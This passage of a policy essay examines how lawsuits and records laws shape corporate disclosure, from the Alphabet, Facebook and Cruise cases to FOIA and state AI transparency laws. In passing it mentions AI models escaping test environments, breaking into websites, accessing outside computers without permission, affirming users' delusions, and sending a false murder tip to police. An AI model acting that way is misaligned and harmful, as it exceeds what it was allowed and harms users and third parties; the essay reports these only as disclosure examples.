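In spring 2018, Google investigators found a fault in Google+, the company's social network, that had let outside developers collect private profile data since 2015. Google kept only two weeks of the relevant logs, so it could only estimate that the fault had exposed hundreds of thousands of users. At the time, Facebook was facing a scandal because Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had harvested its users' data. Investors led by the State of Rhode Island later alleged that Google's legal and policy staff had warned executives in a memo that disclosing the fault would immediately attract regulators, and that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would almost certainly have to testify before Congress.

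The executives allegedly decided to keep quiet. In April and July, Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors there had been "no material changes" to the risks in its last annual report, where it had warned that a security breach could damage its business. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the fault and the memo in October. Alphabet's shares fell by nearly $76 over three days, according to the complaint, and Rhode Island sued within the week.

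A trial judge dismissed the case, but the Ninth Circuit revived the claims about the two quarterly reports. It held that a warning that something "could" or "may" happen can mislead investors if the company knows it has already happened. Alphabet argued that it had fixed the fault before filing either report. The court answered that fixing the fault did not undo three years of exposure at a company whose business depends on users' trust, and that the memo had also described other weaknesses. It upheld the dismissal of claims about ten vaguer statements.

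If the allegations are true, this was a clear case of a chilling effect, in which Google's lawyers wrote down the likely consequences of disclosure and executives chose silence to avoid them. They feared regulators and Congress, not investors. Investors could sue over the silence only because Alphabet, as a listed company, had to describe its risks every quarter and had described them as unchanged.

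In an annual report filed in February 2017, Facebook warned that improper access to user data "could" harm its business, without mentioning that any had occurred. But in September 2015 its staff had noticed Cambridge Analytica collecting large amounts of data, and that December an executive had told the firm that it had broken Facebook's rules. In *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), two of the three Ninth Circuit judges found that the warning could have misled investors, even if Facebook did not yet know how badly the episode would hurt its reputation.

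The third judge, Patrick Bumatay, disagreed because Facebook had never represented that it was free of significant breaches. He had a point, since a landlord who warns that a building could catch fire is not claiming that it never has. But a tenant would reasonably assume that the building is not burning now, and Facebook's problem may still have been going on, because Cambridge Analytica's chief executive had refused to certify that the firm had deleted the data. The majority's rule makes most sense for recent or ongoing problems like this one, and less sense for a small breach that a company dealt with years ago.

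Facebook asked the Supreme Court to overturn the decision. Its petition, quoted in the Court's *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024), described a three-way split among federal appeals courts. According to the petition, the Sixth Circuit does not require companies to mention past incidents in their risk warnings, six other circuits require them to mention an incident they know will harm the business, and the Ninth Circuit requires them to mention past incidents even when they know of no threat of harm. The U.S. Department of Justice disagreed with Facebook, arguing that a risk warning can falsely imply that the risk has not yet come true. The Court heard the case in November 2024 and dismissed it 16 days later without answering the question, so the Ninth Circuit's rule still applies in California.

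Business groups dislike the rule. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Calls on Supreme Court to Clarify Scope of Disclosure Obligations* (2024) complains that it makes companies fill their risk disclosures with "extraneous details of past incidents". Those details would often be the most useful part of an AI company's disclosures, since outsiders have no other way to learn how often a model has escaped its test environment or broken into a website.

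Companies can also respond with boilerplate that doesn't help readers. In *De-Risking Your Risk Disclosures*, written the week after the Alphabet ruling, the law firm Morrison Foerster suggested adding a disclaimer that listing a risk is not a claim that it hasn't already materialized. A reader still cannot tell which of the listed risks have materialized. The firm's other advice, to stop claiming "no material changes" when a disclosed risk has materialized, was better because it removes a false statement, even if it doesn't replace it with a true one.

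### A safe harbor for predictions

The 1995 Act also gave companies a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, such as forecasts and plans. A company is not liable for a forecast if it includes "meaningful cautionary statements" identifying important factors that could make the results differ. If the warnings are inadequate, investors still have to prove that whoever made the forecast knew it was false.

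Two Ninth Circuit cases show what makes a warning "meaningful". Twitter told investors that it would gradually improve a product for advertising mobile apps, and that it was "not there yet". It did not disclose the effects of a software bug it knew about in the product. The court still protected the statement because it was about future work and Twitter had made clear that the work was unfinished. Facebook had disclosed past attacks by hackers and warned that it could not provide "absolute security". The court denied Facebook protection because these broad warnings did not acknowledge the misuse of data that the company already knew about.

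The distinction between these cases is fairly fine, since each company knew of a specific problem and left it out. The main difference is that Twitter was describing a plan, while Facebook presented a past event as a possibility. An AI developer could probably get protection for a statement like "we expect our next model to resist manipulation better" if it explained what might go wrong. It could not get protection for "the model refused 98% of harmful requests in our tests", which reports a past result. A safe harbor for AI safety reports that copied the one in securities law would therefore not protect most of a system card.

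The safe harbor does not cover initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public, so it would not protect forecasts in the share-offering document that nonprofits quoted against Anthropic in November. Investors who buy the shares can also generally sue over a materially false registration statement without proving that the company knew it was false. A developer preparing to go public therefore has more reason than usual to list every risk it can think of and to worry about optimistic statements.

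### How companies respond to the threat

The threat of a lawsuit could change how much a company discloses, how early it reports bad news, and how specific its wording is. These can change independently, so a company might publish fewer forecasts but warn investors sooner when profits are about to fall.

*Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) provides the strongest evidence that lawsuits reduce disclosure. It examines how companies changed their disclosures after facing class actions over disclosure, using 827 suits filed between 1996 and 2005. It found no evidence that the companies disclosed more or better information afterwards, and consistent evidence that they disclosed less. All of these suits came after the 1995 Act, so the safe harbor did not prevent the decline.

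However, a lawsuit usually follows a fall in the share price, and managers of a struggling company may not want to make forecasts even if nobody sues them. Later research on sued companies found that after a lawsuit, managers forecast good earnings news less often and later, but bad news more often and earlier. Many companies that had not published forecasts before their legal trouble began to publish them. If this is right, part of the decline that Rogers and Van Buskirk found may be a loss of optimistic forecasts, which investors would miss less than warnings.

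Being at risk of a lawsuit is also different from being sued. In 2019, the American Accounting Association reported on research into this risk in one of its journals, *The Accounting Review*. The researchers concluded that "lower litigation risk reduces the likelihood and frequency of earnings forecasts". The association called this arguably the most persuasive evidence to date on the question, though it was praising its own journal. The finding is important because it contradicts the usual argument that protecting companies from lawsuits encourages them to disclose more.

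*Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (Skinner 1994) and the research that followed it offer a plausible explanation, which is that managers volunteer bad news early to reduce the cost of a later lawsuit. Suppose a company knows in May that it will have to report terrible results in July. If it warns investors now, there might be a 10% chance of a lawsuit costing $20 million, for an expected cost of $2 million. If it waits, more people will buy shares at too high a price, the price will fall more sharply, and investors will ask what the managers knew in May. The chance of a lawsuit might then be 30% and the cost $40 million, for an expected cost of $12 million. The warning therefore saves an expected $10 million. If investors could not sue, it would save nothing, and the managers might as well wait in case results improved in June.

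A reasonable counterargument, which researchers associate with Francis, Philbrick and Schipper's *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosures* (1994), is that a warning can itself lower the share price and provoke the lawsuit managers want to avoid, which gives them a reason to withhold it. The two explanations are hard to test against each other because cause runs both ways. Companies that expect to be sued have the most reason to issue warnings, so companies that issue them may be sued more often even if warnings reduce the risk of a lawsuit.

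In *Does disclosure deter or trigger litigation?* (2005), Field, Lowry and Shu concluded that disclosure potentially deters certain types of lawsuit. This offers some support for Skinner's explanation, but it does not mean that every warning reduces the risk of every kind of lawsuit.

Evidence about wording is more limited. A 2011 study by Rogers, Van Buskirk and Sarah Zechman found that companies with overly optimistic disclosures were more likely to face shareholder lawsuits, according to the business magazine strategy+business. This gives companies a reason to tone down their claims, though they can do that by being either more accurate or less specific.

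Courts have recently ruled for companies whose statements were hedged or precise. In August 2025 a judge in California dismissed a suit against the software company GitLab over its AI features, partly because its executives had repeatedly used phrases like "we believe" and "we feel". Former employees had also failed to name any feature that underperformed. In December, the Ninth Circuit ruled for Tesla in a case about its driving software. It helped Tesla that Elon Musk had claimed precisely that people could drive more safely with the software's help, not that it drove more safely than people. The judges also thought fraud was less likely because Tesla had warned about how complex the technology was.

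Pao and colleagues, who describe both rulings, expect that companies may move towards "broader, less precise descriptions" of AI, and they call this shift unfortunate but foreseeable. Their prediction is an informed guess by lawyers who advise such companies. The Tesla ruling is a reason to doubt that vagueness is always safest.

### What investors used against Cruise

The lawsuit over Cruise's driverless cars is the closest securities case to a dispute over AI safety disclosures. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her. Cruise told reporters that the car had braked hard but did not mention that it had dragged her.

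Pao and colleagues write that the judge tested this story against the full account that Cruise owed to regulators. But NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a 2024 settlement between Cruise and the federal road safety agency, shows that Cruise left the dragging out of its early required reports as well. Cruise gave the agency a full video on 3 October, but did not mention the dragging in the written report it filed later that day or in the follow-up report on 11 October. No required report described the dragging until 3 November. By then, the California Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended Cruise's permit, and Cruise had told the public what happened. Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty.

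The duty to report therefore did not produce an honest written account soon enough to expose Cruise's misleading public one. It did require Cruise to put its version of events in writing, which let the agency check that version against the video and punish the company for inaccuracies. That is useful only when a regulator has independent evidence, and few regulators have such evidence of what a chatbot said.

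The most damaging evidence about the accident came from a report that Cruise itself published, after hiring the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response. According to the opinion in *In re: General Motors Company Securities Litigation* (on FindLaw), the investigators found that the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had insisted on approving every video and media statement, and that he and other executives had stuck to the incomplete story after learning about the dragging. The judge, Shalina Kumar, relied on these findings when she concluded that Vogt and Cruise had plausibly misled the public on purpose. A lawyer could reasonably advise the next company in this position to keep its investigation private.

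An earlier safety disclosure helped the defendants. Investors claimed that Cruise's cars were not "fully driverless", because remote workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Judge Kumar dismissed most of these claims. Cruise's parent company, General Motors (GM), had explained that the phrase meant there was no driver in the car. Cruise had also discussed its remote operators in a published safety report, so it was hard to argue that it had concealed them.

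| What the companies claimed | Ruling in March 2025 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The cars were "fully driverless" | Dismissed | True in the sense the companies had explained; Cruise had disclosed its remote operators |
| The cars ran with "the human out of the loop" | Dismissed | Plausibly false, but too little evidence that the executive who made the claim knew it |
| The cars had "Level 4" autonomy | Allowed against Cruise, Vogt and the chief operating officer; dismissed against GM | The cars plausibly failed an industry definition, and the Cruise executives had data that should have told them |
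| The cars were safer than human drivers | Dismissed | No figures on human drivers to compare |
| The car had stopped after the accident | Allowed against Cruise and Vogt | They left out the dragging and plausibly knew about it |

A society of automotive engineers defines a "Level 4" system as one that performs the entire driving task under the conditions it is designed for and reaches a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong. Cruise's remote staff allegedly took over part of the driving 2% to 4% of the time, and its cars often got stranded in traffic.

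Pao and his co-authors conclude in both articles that technical terms are riskier than plain English. The ruling partly supports this, because Kumar could measure the claim against an official definition. But "the human out of the loop" is plain English, and she found it plausibly false. "Fully driverless" was safe because the companies had explained what they meant by it and disclosed the facts that might have made it misleading. On this reading, being open about its remote operators protected Cruise better than simple wording would have.

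The table also shows that executives who read detailed safety reports are easier to sue than those who read summaries, which gives them a reason to avoid the details. Cruise's executives had to defend their "Level 4" claims because they received safety assessments and monthly figures on remote assistance. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, had made similar claims and chaired Cruise's board, but the investors could not show that she had seen data contradicting them. Connecticut now requires quarterly risk summaries for AI developers' officers and directors, which will make it harder for them to claim ignorance.

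The judge has since dismissed the claims against GM. Paul, Weiss' *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), an announcement by GM's lawyers, explains that the judge had mistakenly let some claims go forward against GM over statements about Cruise's readiness for business. Former Cruise executives had made those statements, as Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026) also reports. At the end of May, the investors asked the judge to let them sue as a class (Kim (2026), in *GM Investors Seek Cert. In Cruise AV Securities Fraud Suit*). By then, more than two and a half years after the accident, nobody had proved fraud.

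### AI safety reports next to investor statements

Pao and colleagues expect lawyers to compare what AI developers write under the new transparency laws with what they tell investors. In their example, a company's transparency report describes incident reporting for one family of models, but its chief executive tells investors that the company has robust incident reporting across all AI systems that customers build on those models. Investors can then use the report to show that the claim was too broad. Pao and colleagues suggest checking every investor statement for words like "all", "every" and "fully".

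Investors might also be able to sue over a system card directly. Cruise argued that its statements to reporters about the accident had nothing to do with GM's shares. Kumar rejected this because the statements appeared in widely read media and analysts would have considered them when valuing GM. She cited an earlier case in which even technical information in medical journals could count if analysts used them. Analysts who follow a listed AI company have good reason to read its system cards, since a model's weaknesses affect who will buy it.

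A developer that finds a mismatch between its safety disclosures and its statements to investors can change either one. Suppose its system card reports that the model affirmed delusions in 2% of tests, and its chief executive tells investors that the problem is "solved". The company can stop its chief executive from saying that, which would be an accountability effect, or replace the figure in the next card with a sentence about "continued progress", which would be a chilling effect. Pao and colleagues recommend that the legal, investor and communications teams jointly review all AI-related statements. This should catch exaggerations, but it also gives people whose job is to prevent lawsuits a say in how researchers describe their results.

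California's SB 53 limits what such a review can remove from disclosures about catastrophic risk. The 2% figure has less protection because the statute's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover delusions in individual users.

### How far the findings apply to system cards

Under the rule from the Alphabet and Facebook cases, an AI developer gives any reader a false impression if it writes that its agents "could" access outside computers without permission after one of them already has. A state attorney general could use the same reasoning in a consumer protection case, even if no investors were involved. Developers can avoid the problem by describing the incident, as Anthropic did with the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

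The finding about optimism probably also applies to AI companies. Florida based most of its complaint against OpenAI on advertising, and the Cruise investors based theirs on claims about what the cars could do.

The research on early bad news is a much weaker guide. Managers who hide poor earnings will usually have to report them within months, so they are only choosing when investors find out, but an AI developer that hides a poor test result may never have to reveal it. In the earlier example, the expected cost was $2 million for a warning and $12 million for waiting, because the results were certain to come out. If the chance of exposure were only 10%, the expected cost of waiting would fall to $1.2 million, less than the cost of a warning. With these numbers, disclosure costs less only when the chance of exposure is above one in six. Chat logs, outside testers and whistleblowers all raise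 that chance for AI companies, but nobody knows by how much.

Investors, unlike injured users, can also treat a fall in the share price as a measure of their loss, and thousands of them can rely on the same figures in a single case. GM's shares, for example, fell by about 2.3%, about 4.8% and nearly 3% on three days when news about Cruise came out. The man in the stroke example has to prove his own injury and its cause, and the next injured user has to do the same. The threat of lawsuits that made companies warn investors about earnings is therefore likely to be weaker when the people at risk are users.

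Investors also have different interests from users. They lose money when a company surprises them, whether or not its product is dangerous. A developer could truthfully tell investors that its chatbot affirms delusions, keep selling it, and owe its shareholders nothing, however many users it harmed. If the harm were too small or scattered to move the share price, investors would have no loss to sue over, even if the company had lied to them.

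Rogers and Van Buskirk's finding that companies disclosed less after being sued is harder to dismiss. Earnings forecasts are voluntary, and so is most of the detail in a system card, including the 73.5% score that the Raines quoted against OpenAI. A company that stops forecasting must still publish its actual earnings every quarter, but a developer that stopped publishing such scores would not have to disclose them later.

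## What freedom of information practice shows about openness and candour

A developer can leave a poor test result out of its system card but still send it to a government, because a law requires it or because officials asked. Outsiders can sometimes get the result from that government. Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966, anyone may ask a federal agency for its records without giving a reason, and the agency has to release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. US states, Britain and the European Union have similar laws for their own public bodies.

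Officials and companies have warned for decades that people write less frankly when outsiders may read what they write. Researchers have tested this claim by studying British civil servants and American central bankers, and courts have had to decide how much weight to give it.

### Who asks for government records

Congress expected journalists to be among the main users of FOIA, but Kwoka, a law professor, cites a 2006 count in which they made only 6% of requests to 17 departments and large agencies. She roughly estimates that more than half of all federal requests now come from people seeking their own immigration records. At the agencies that regulate business, businesses make most of the requests. Kwoka's *FOIA, Inc* (2016) documented this business use from the request logs of six agencies, and her *Testimony on Fees* (2022) added several more agencies. The Federal Trade Commission figure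 comes from a review of her work on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new research.

| Agency | Share of requests from commercial requesters |
|---|---|
| Defense Logistics Agency (military supplies) | 95.6% |
| Mine Safety and Health Administration | 84.9% |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 79.4% |
| Food and Drug Administration | 74.9% |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | 74.9% |
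| Occupational Safety and Health Administration | 70.0% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 68.6% |
| Wage and Hour Division (pay and working hours) | 56.9% |
| Federal Trade Commission | about a third |

Kwoka's follow-up, *Inside FOIA, Inc* (2016), explains that these businesses use requests to research competitors, check companies they might buy, and collect material for lawsuits. Some request records in bulk and sell access to them. As early as 1978, Congress's auditors found that businesses and law firms had made 58% of the requests they studied, mostly for purposes "not contemplated by the Congress".

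An investor who quotes a system card written for engineers is therefore doing something ordinary and possibly useful. Consulting firms sent the Environmental Protection Agency most of its requests about particular properties, because their clients wanted to know whether land was contaminated before buying it.

Kwoka's main complaint is about cost. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spent $33.6 million on FOIA in 2013 and recovered $328,438 in fees from commercial requesters, about 1% of what it spent. She thinks commercial requests may crowd out those from journalists. She wants agencies to publish routinely requested records before anyone asks, rather than restrict requests. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with an online search tool for properties. Publishing in advance works less well when somebody has to check each record for secrets. The FDA issues 10,000 to 12,000 inspection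 forms a year, and requesters ask for only about a quarter to a third of them, so publishing them all would mean much more checking.

### Two exemptions meant to protect candour

Exemption 5 covers an agency's internal papers, including those that record officials' deliberations. A document is deliberative if it came before a decision and was part of the discussion that led to it. The exemption generally does not cover facts that the agency can separate from the opinions. If an official at a testing agency writes "I don't think this model is ready" in an email, the agency can probably withhold the email but may have to release an attached table of results. Since 2016, agencies have not been able to use the protection for deliberations to withhold records that are at least 25 years old.

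Exemption 5 is based on the idea that officials will give worse advice if they expect it to become public. When the Supreme Court recognised a similar privilege for presidents in 1974, it relied on "human experience" for this point and cited no data.

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency gets from someone outside the government. Public Citizen's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* explains that, for decades, courts treated information as confidential if releasing it would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. The second test matters most for candour, and a dispute over nuclear safety reports changed how courts apply it.

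### The nuclear industry's confidential reports

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a presidential commission recommended that the industry set and police its own standards. The power companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspected each plant about every 17 months and judged it against standards stricter than the law. INPO also analysed accidents and equipment failures at plants and warned the other operators about them.

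INPO gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) copies of these warnings on condition that it not publish them without INPO's consent. The warnings drew on candid comments from plant employees, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group within Public Citizen, requested them from the NRC under FOIA. Public Citizen is also one of the nonprofits that sued five AI developers in November 2026.

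The NRC refused, and the case lasted more than eight years. A trial judge ruled in 1986 that publication would impair the NRC's ability to get such reports. The federal appeals court in Washington wanted evidence of exactly how the reports' quality would suffer, and sent the case back. The trial judge ruled for the NRC again in 1990, this time stressing the NRC's efficiency and effectiveness, and the appeals court again found the evidence insufficient. But two of the three appeal judges suggested that the full court reconsider the test. The U.S. Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) gives this history.

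The full court did so in August 1992 and ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four. It kept the old test for business information that a company must give an agency, reasoning that the company would have to keep supplying it and the government mainly needed it to be reliable. When a company gave information voluntarily, the government needed it to keep doing so, so the court allowed the agency to withhold anything of a kind that the company would not customarily release to the public.

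Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court the next year, wrote for the four dissenters, who objected that this departed from precedent, conflicted with FOIA's main purpose and ignored what the requested information was about. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 1993, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

AI developers could easily use this ruling, since much of what they tell governments is voluntary. But it is poor evidence that publicity would have made the nuclear reports worse. The appeals court had twice asked for proof of that, but the full court then decided the case by removing the need for proof. Nobody tested the claim by publishing the reports and checking whether later ones got worse.

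The best account of what might have happened is in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. INPO's officials said that workers would be less open with inspectors, and that power companies would become defensive and aim to meet the legal minimum instead of trying to exceed it. The second point is more persuasive, because INPO's reports listed failures to meet a standard that the law did not impose, and a newspaper might present such a failure as a violation. An AI developer that runs harder tests than its rivals faces the same problem when it publishes the results. Still, INPO had an interest in secrecy, and GAO reported the officials' opinion without testing it.

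GAO did find that the public lost some safety information. The NRC issued about 90 safety notices a year, which anyone could read. Over two years, its staff dropped about 12 planned notices, or about one in 16 of those the public would otherwise have seen, because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One dropped notice was about relief valves with incorrectly set nozzles at three plants, a fault that could disable a safety system. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of what INPO had sent out.

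The NRC also had a simpler way to keep INPO's plant inspection reports from FOIA requesters. Its inspectors had to read the reports at the plant, but NRC rules barred them from taking the reports away or copying them. FOIA covers agency records, so a requester can't normally get a report that an official has read and handed back. A government could keep an AI developer's internal risk assessment from requesters in the same way, by reviewing it on the company's own computers.

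Nuclear power companies still had to report safety events directly to the NRC, and those reports were public. Anyone could therefore learn that a pump had failed, even though INPO's analysis of the cause stayed private.

### Confidential without proof of harm

In 2019 the Supreme Court went further than the ruling on the nuclear reports. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store received from food stamps. It won at trial, partly because the judge was not convinced that any competitive harm would be substantial. The department did not appeal, so a grocers' trade association took over the case, according to FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020).

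The Court ruled for the grocers by six votes to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The company no longer has to show substantial competitive harm, even for information it was required to provide. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor, would still have required the owner to show some genuine harm to its business.

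Congress had already made secrecy harder to justify with a 2016 amendment, which lets an agency use an exemption only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. The amendment did not apply to the *Argus Leader*'s request, which was made several years earlier. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York applied the amendment to Exemption 4 in a journalist's case about drug trial records, and found foreseeable harm to the company's commercial or financial interests.

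It is unclear whether the prospect of a lawsuit or a damaging headline counts as such harm. Under the old competitive harm test, the appeals court in Washington had said that the harm had to come from a competitor's use of the information, so embarrassing publicity about, for example, breaches of safety law did not count. That distinction makes sense for AI companies too, because a developer's good claim to keep its training methods from rivals is much stronger than any claim to hide a known danger from users.

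### Do officials write less when others can read it?

Britain's Freedom of Information Act took effect in 2005. Tony Blair, whose government had passed it, later called it a mistake, partly because he thought it discouraged frank discussion. Hazell, Worthy and Glover (2010) published the first systematic evaluation, *The impact of the Freedom of Information Act on central government*. They interviewed officials, requesters and journalists, surveyed requesters and studied stories in the national press. They found "very little evidence" of a significant chilling effect, as the BBC (2010) reported.

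They also found less benefit than the Act's supporters had hoped for. According to a transcript on openparliament.ca, Worthy told Canadian MPs that the Act had made little difference to the quality of government decisions and had not improved trust, partly because the few stories that reached the press were usually negative. Worthy and Hazell argue in *Disruptive or beneficial?* that the Act did make government more transparent and accountable. In 2016, an official commission similarly concluded that the Act was "generally working well".

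The British finding has two weaknesses as evidence about candour. First, it relies on what officials told interviewers. Officials who avoid writing things down may not want to admit it, while those who disliked the Act had a reason to exaggerate the problem, so the bias could run either way. Second, the Act has exemptions for policy advice, although officials must often weigh them against the public interest. The study therefore suggests that officials can still write frankly under openness rules when they have some protection, but it doesn't show what would happen without any.

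Officials' habits may also have changed since 2010. Worthy warns in *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20* (2025) that private communication channels could undermine the Act's benefits. An official who moves an argument from email to a disappearing message is as frank as before but leaves no record, so an interview about candour could miss the change.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, provides evidence that doesn't depend on what anyone admits. Its interest-rate committee had recorded its meetings since the 1970s, and most members believed that staff erased the tapes after using them to write the minutes. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had kept typed transcripts. The committee then agreed to publish them after a delay of about five years. Researchers could therefore compare what members said before and after they learned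 that their words would be published.

In a 2008 article, "Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent", Ellen Meade and David Stasavage looked for members who voiced disagreement with Greenspan's interest-rate proposals during the discussion, a more sensitive measure than formal votes. Members became less likely to disagree aloud after 1993.

In "Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC" (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used software to sort the same transcripts by topic. They compared new members with experienced ones, because newcomers have more reputation to gain or lose. After 1993, newcomers brought more data and covered more topics when the committee discussed the economy, which suggests that they prepared more carefully. When the committee discussed what to do about interest rates, newcomers joined in less and stayed closer to Greenspan's themes.

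The researchers then measured how far other members, and Greenspan in particular, took up the topics a member had raised. Newcomers became more influential by this measure, so the researchers concluded that the gain from preparation probably outweighed the loss from conformity. That conclusion is less secure than the two findings behind it, because how far others take up a remark doesn't show whether it was right.

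The central bank study is closer than the British one to what AI companies fear from legal discovery. At the Federal Reserve, as in discovery, outsiders may read a person's exact words with the person's name attached. If the comparison holds, a researcher who expects a lawyer to read a test report will check the figures more carefully, and a colleague who thinks the company should delay the launch will be less willing to say so in writing. The company might then have better evidence but fewer people willing to argue about it. At the Federal Reserve, even a five-year delay before publication did not prevent this reluctance to disagree, although some members had left by the time their words came out.

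The comparison is limited because a central banker risked little by keeping quiet, while a safety researcher who says nothing about a danger might have to explain that silence in court.

### Requests meant to wear people down

Some people seem to file freedom of information requests more to burden the recipient than to get the records. Over a few days in July 2009, climate researchers at the University of East Anglia received about 60 requests, many of them copied from a template on a blog that criticised their work. British law lets public bodies refuse vexatious requests. However, a later inquiry criticised the university for a long-standing lack of openness, which had helped to provoke its critics.

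In the United States, a group that disputed mainstream climate science used Virginia's records law in 2011 to request thousands of emails written by Michael Mann, a climate scientist who had worked at the University of Virginia. The state's supreme court sided with the university in 2014 under an exemption for unpublished research. The court considered harm to staff recruitment and free thought as well as financial loss.

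Supporters of open records argue that narrow exemptions like this one solve the problem without anyone judging the requester's motives. In a third case, in 2015, a campaign group that opposed genetically modified crops requested the emails of university scientists who had defended the crops, and many scientists called this harassment. The emails showed that the agricultural company Monsanto had given $25,000 to one scientist's public outreach programme. That donation would have stayed secret under an exemption for hostile requesters, but not under one for draft research.

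Even with narrow exemptions, someone has to read thousands of emails to decide which ones qualify, and the Virginia case took three years. A large AI company can pay lawyers to do this, but an individual researcher named in the requests may decide to write fewer emails.

### What the public can get from governments about AI

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exempts developers' incident reports and risk summaries from the state's public records law, along with reports from employees who work on such risks. The legislators' stated reason is that releasing these records could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. They did not say that developers would otherwise stop reporting, and did not need to, because a developer that fails to report an incident can face a penalty of up to $1 million.

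Confidentiality could still affect how much a developer writes. The reporting form has to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. A company worried that its report will become public could meet that requirement in a few sentences. If it trusts the state to keep the report private, it may add details that help officials understand the failure.

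California has nevertheless chosen more secrecy for AI incidents than the nuclear industry had. The public could read the power companies' event reports but not INPO's analysis. For AI, even the fact that an incident occurred is confidential unless the developer or an official reveals it.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern in the version introduced in January 2026, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026). It exempts incident reports from the state's records law, even after the regulator passes them to other public bodies. The exemption for internal risk assessments refers to assessments made under section 1421, but the duty to send summaries to the regulator is in section 1422. The drafters seem to have adapted California's wording and moved the duty without correcting the reference. A requester could argue that the summaries are not exempt,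 but a court would probably follow the legislators' obvious intention, and the general protection for trade secrets would cover some of the contents anyway.

Neither state can decide what a federal agency releases. California officials may send incident reports to the federal government, and FOIA would then govern the federal copy. Under the *Argus Leader* ruling, Exemption 4 would probably protect that copy if the developer had kept the information private. An exemption from a records law does not stop a plaintiff from requesting the developer's own copy in discovery.

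Several useful records fall outside these exemptions. A California developer can set its own reasonable schedule for sending risk summaries if it tells the state in writing. The law exempts the summaries but doesn't mention letters about the schedule. These letters could show that a company chose to report once a year instead of every three months. When a developer redacts a document it has to publish, it must generally tell readers what kind of information it removed and why.

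Incidents too minor to fall under SB 53 could be easier to investigate. A journalist could use Pennsylvania's records law to ask the Philadelphia police for any notice Anthropic sent them about the false murder tip, or use FOIA to request any notices it sent to federal agencies. Those federal notices might identify organisations that Anthropic left unnamed. The agencies could withhold details of security weaknesses, but would find it harder to call the rest confidential if Anthropic had already published most of it.

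Governments also test models themselves. Exemption 4 would cover unpublished technical details that a developer voluntarily gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tested GPT-5.3-Codex. It would not generally cover the centre's own results, because it applies only to information that an agency obtains from someone else. A federal appeals court applied that distinction in 2010 when it ruled against the Federal Reserve over Bloomberg's request for records of emergency loans. The centre could still withhold any results that would reveal the developer's secrets, as well as drafts and opinions under Exemption 5.

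An agency can reveal information by saying that it has no records. Kwoka reports that firms checking on a company before a deal learn a lot when the Securities and Exchange Commission replies that it has no investigative records. Similarly, if California told a requester that it held no incident reports from one developer but refused to answer about another, the requester could guess that it held reports from the second. To prevent this, officials would have to refuse to answer in both cases.

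The European Union grants a broader right of access, which also covers documents that EU bodies receive from companies. Officials can refuse a request if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The AI Act also requires them to respect the confidentiality of what developers send them. A request for the full risk report that a developer files under the EU's code of practice will therefore face strong objections.

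Drug companies made similar objections, but in 2020 the EU's highest court rejected PTC Therapeutics' attempt to stop the European Medicines Agency from releasing a clinical study report. PTC wanted the whole report treated as confidential, but the court required it to explain how releasing particular passages would harm the company. If the courts treated AI reports the same way, a developer could protect its training methods but would struggle to withhold a whole chapter of safety results. AI developers would answer that, unlike a clinical report, a detailed account of a model's weaknesses might teach readers how to misuse the product it describes.

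California will give the public some information about incidents in a yearly report, the first of which is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first report is due a year later. Officials have to anonymize and combine the information, which will be difficult with so few large developers, because a reader who follows the news could often match a detailed description to a company. Officials may respond by publishing little more than a count of incidents.

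## When a developer gains by staying silent or by not testing

If officials publish little about AI incidents, the public learns about a model's weaknesses mainly from its developer, which decides what to test and then what to publish. Economists began to model these two decisions for ordinary products in the early 1980s. Their models help explain why the threat of lawsuits could lead a company to hide a bad result, and why a duty to publish every result could lead it to run fewer tests.

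### Why a seller might disclose everything

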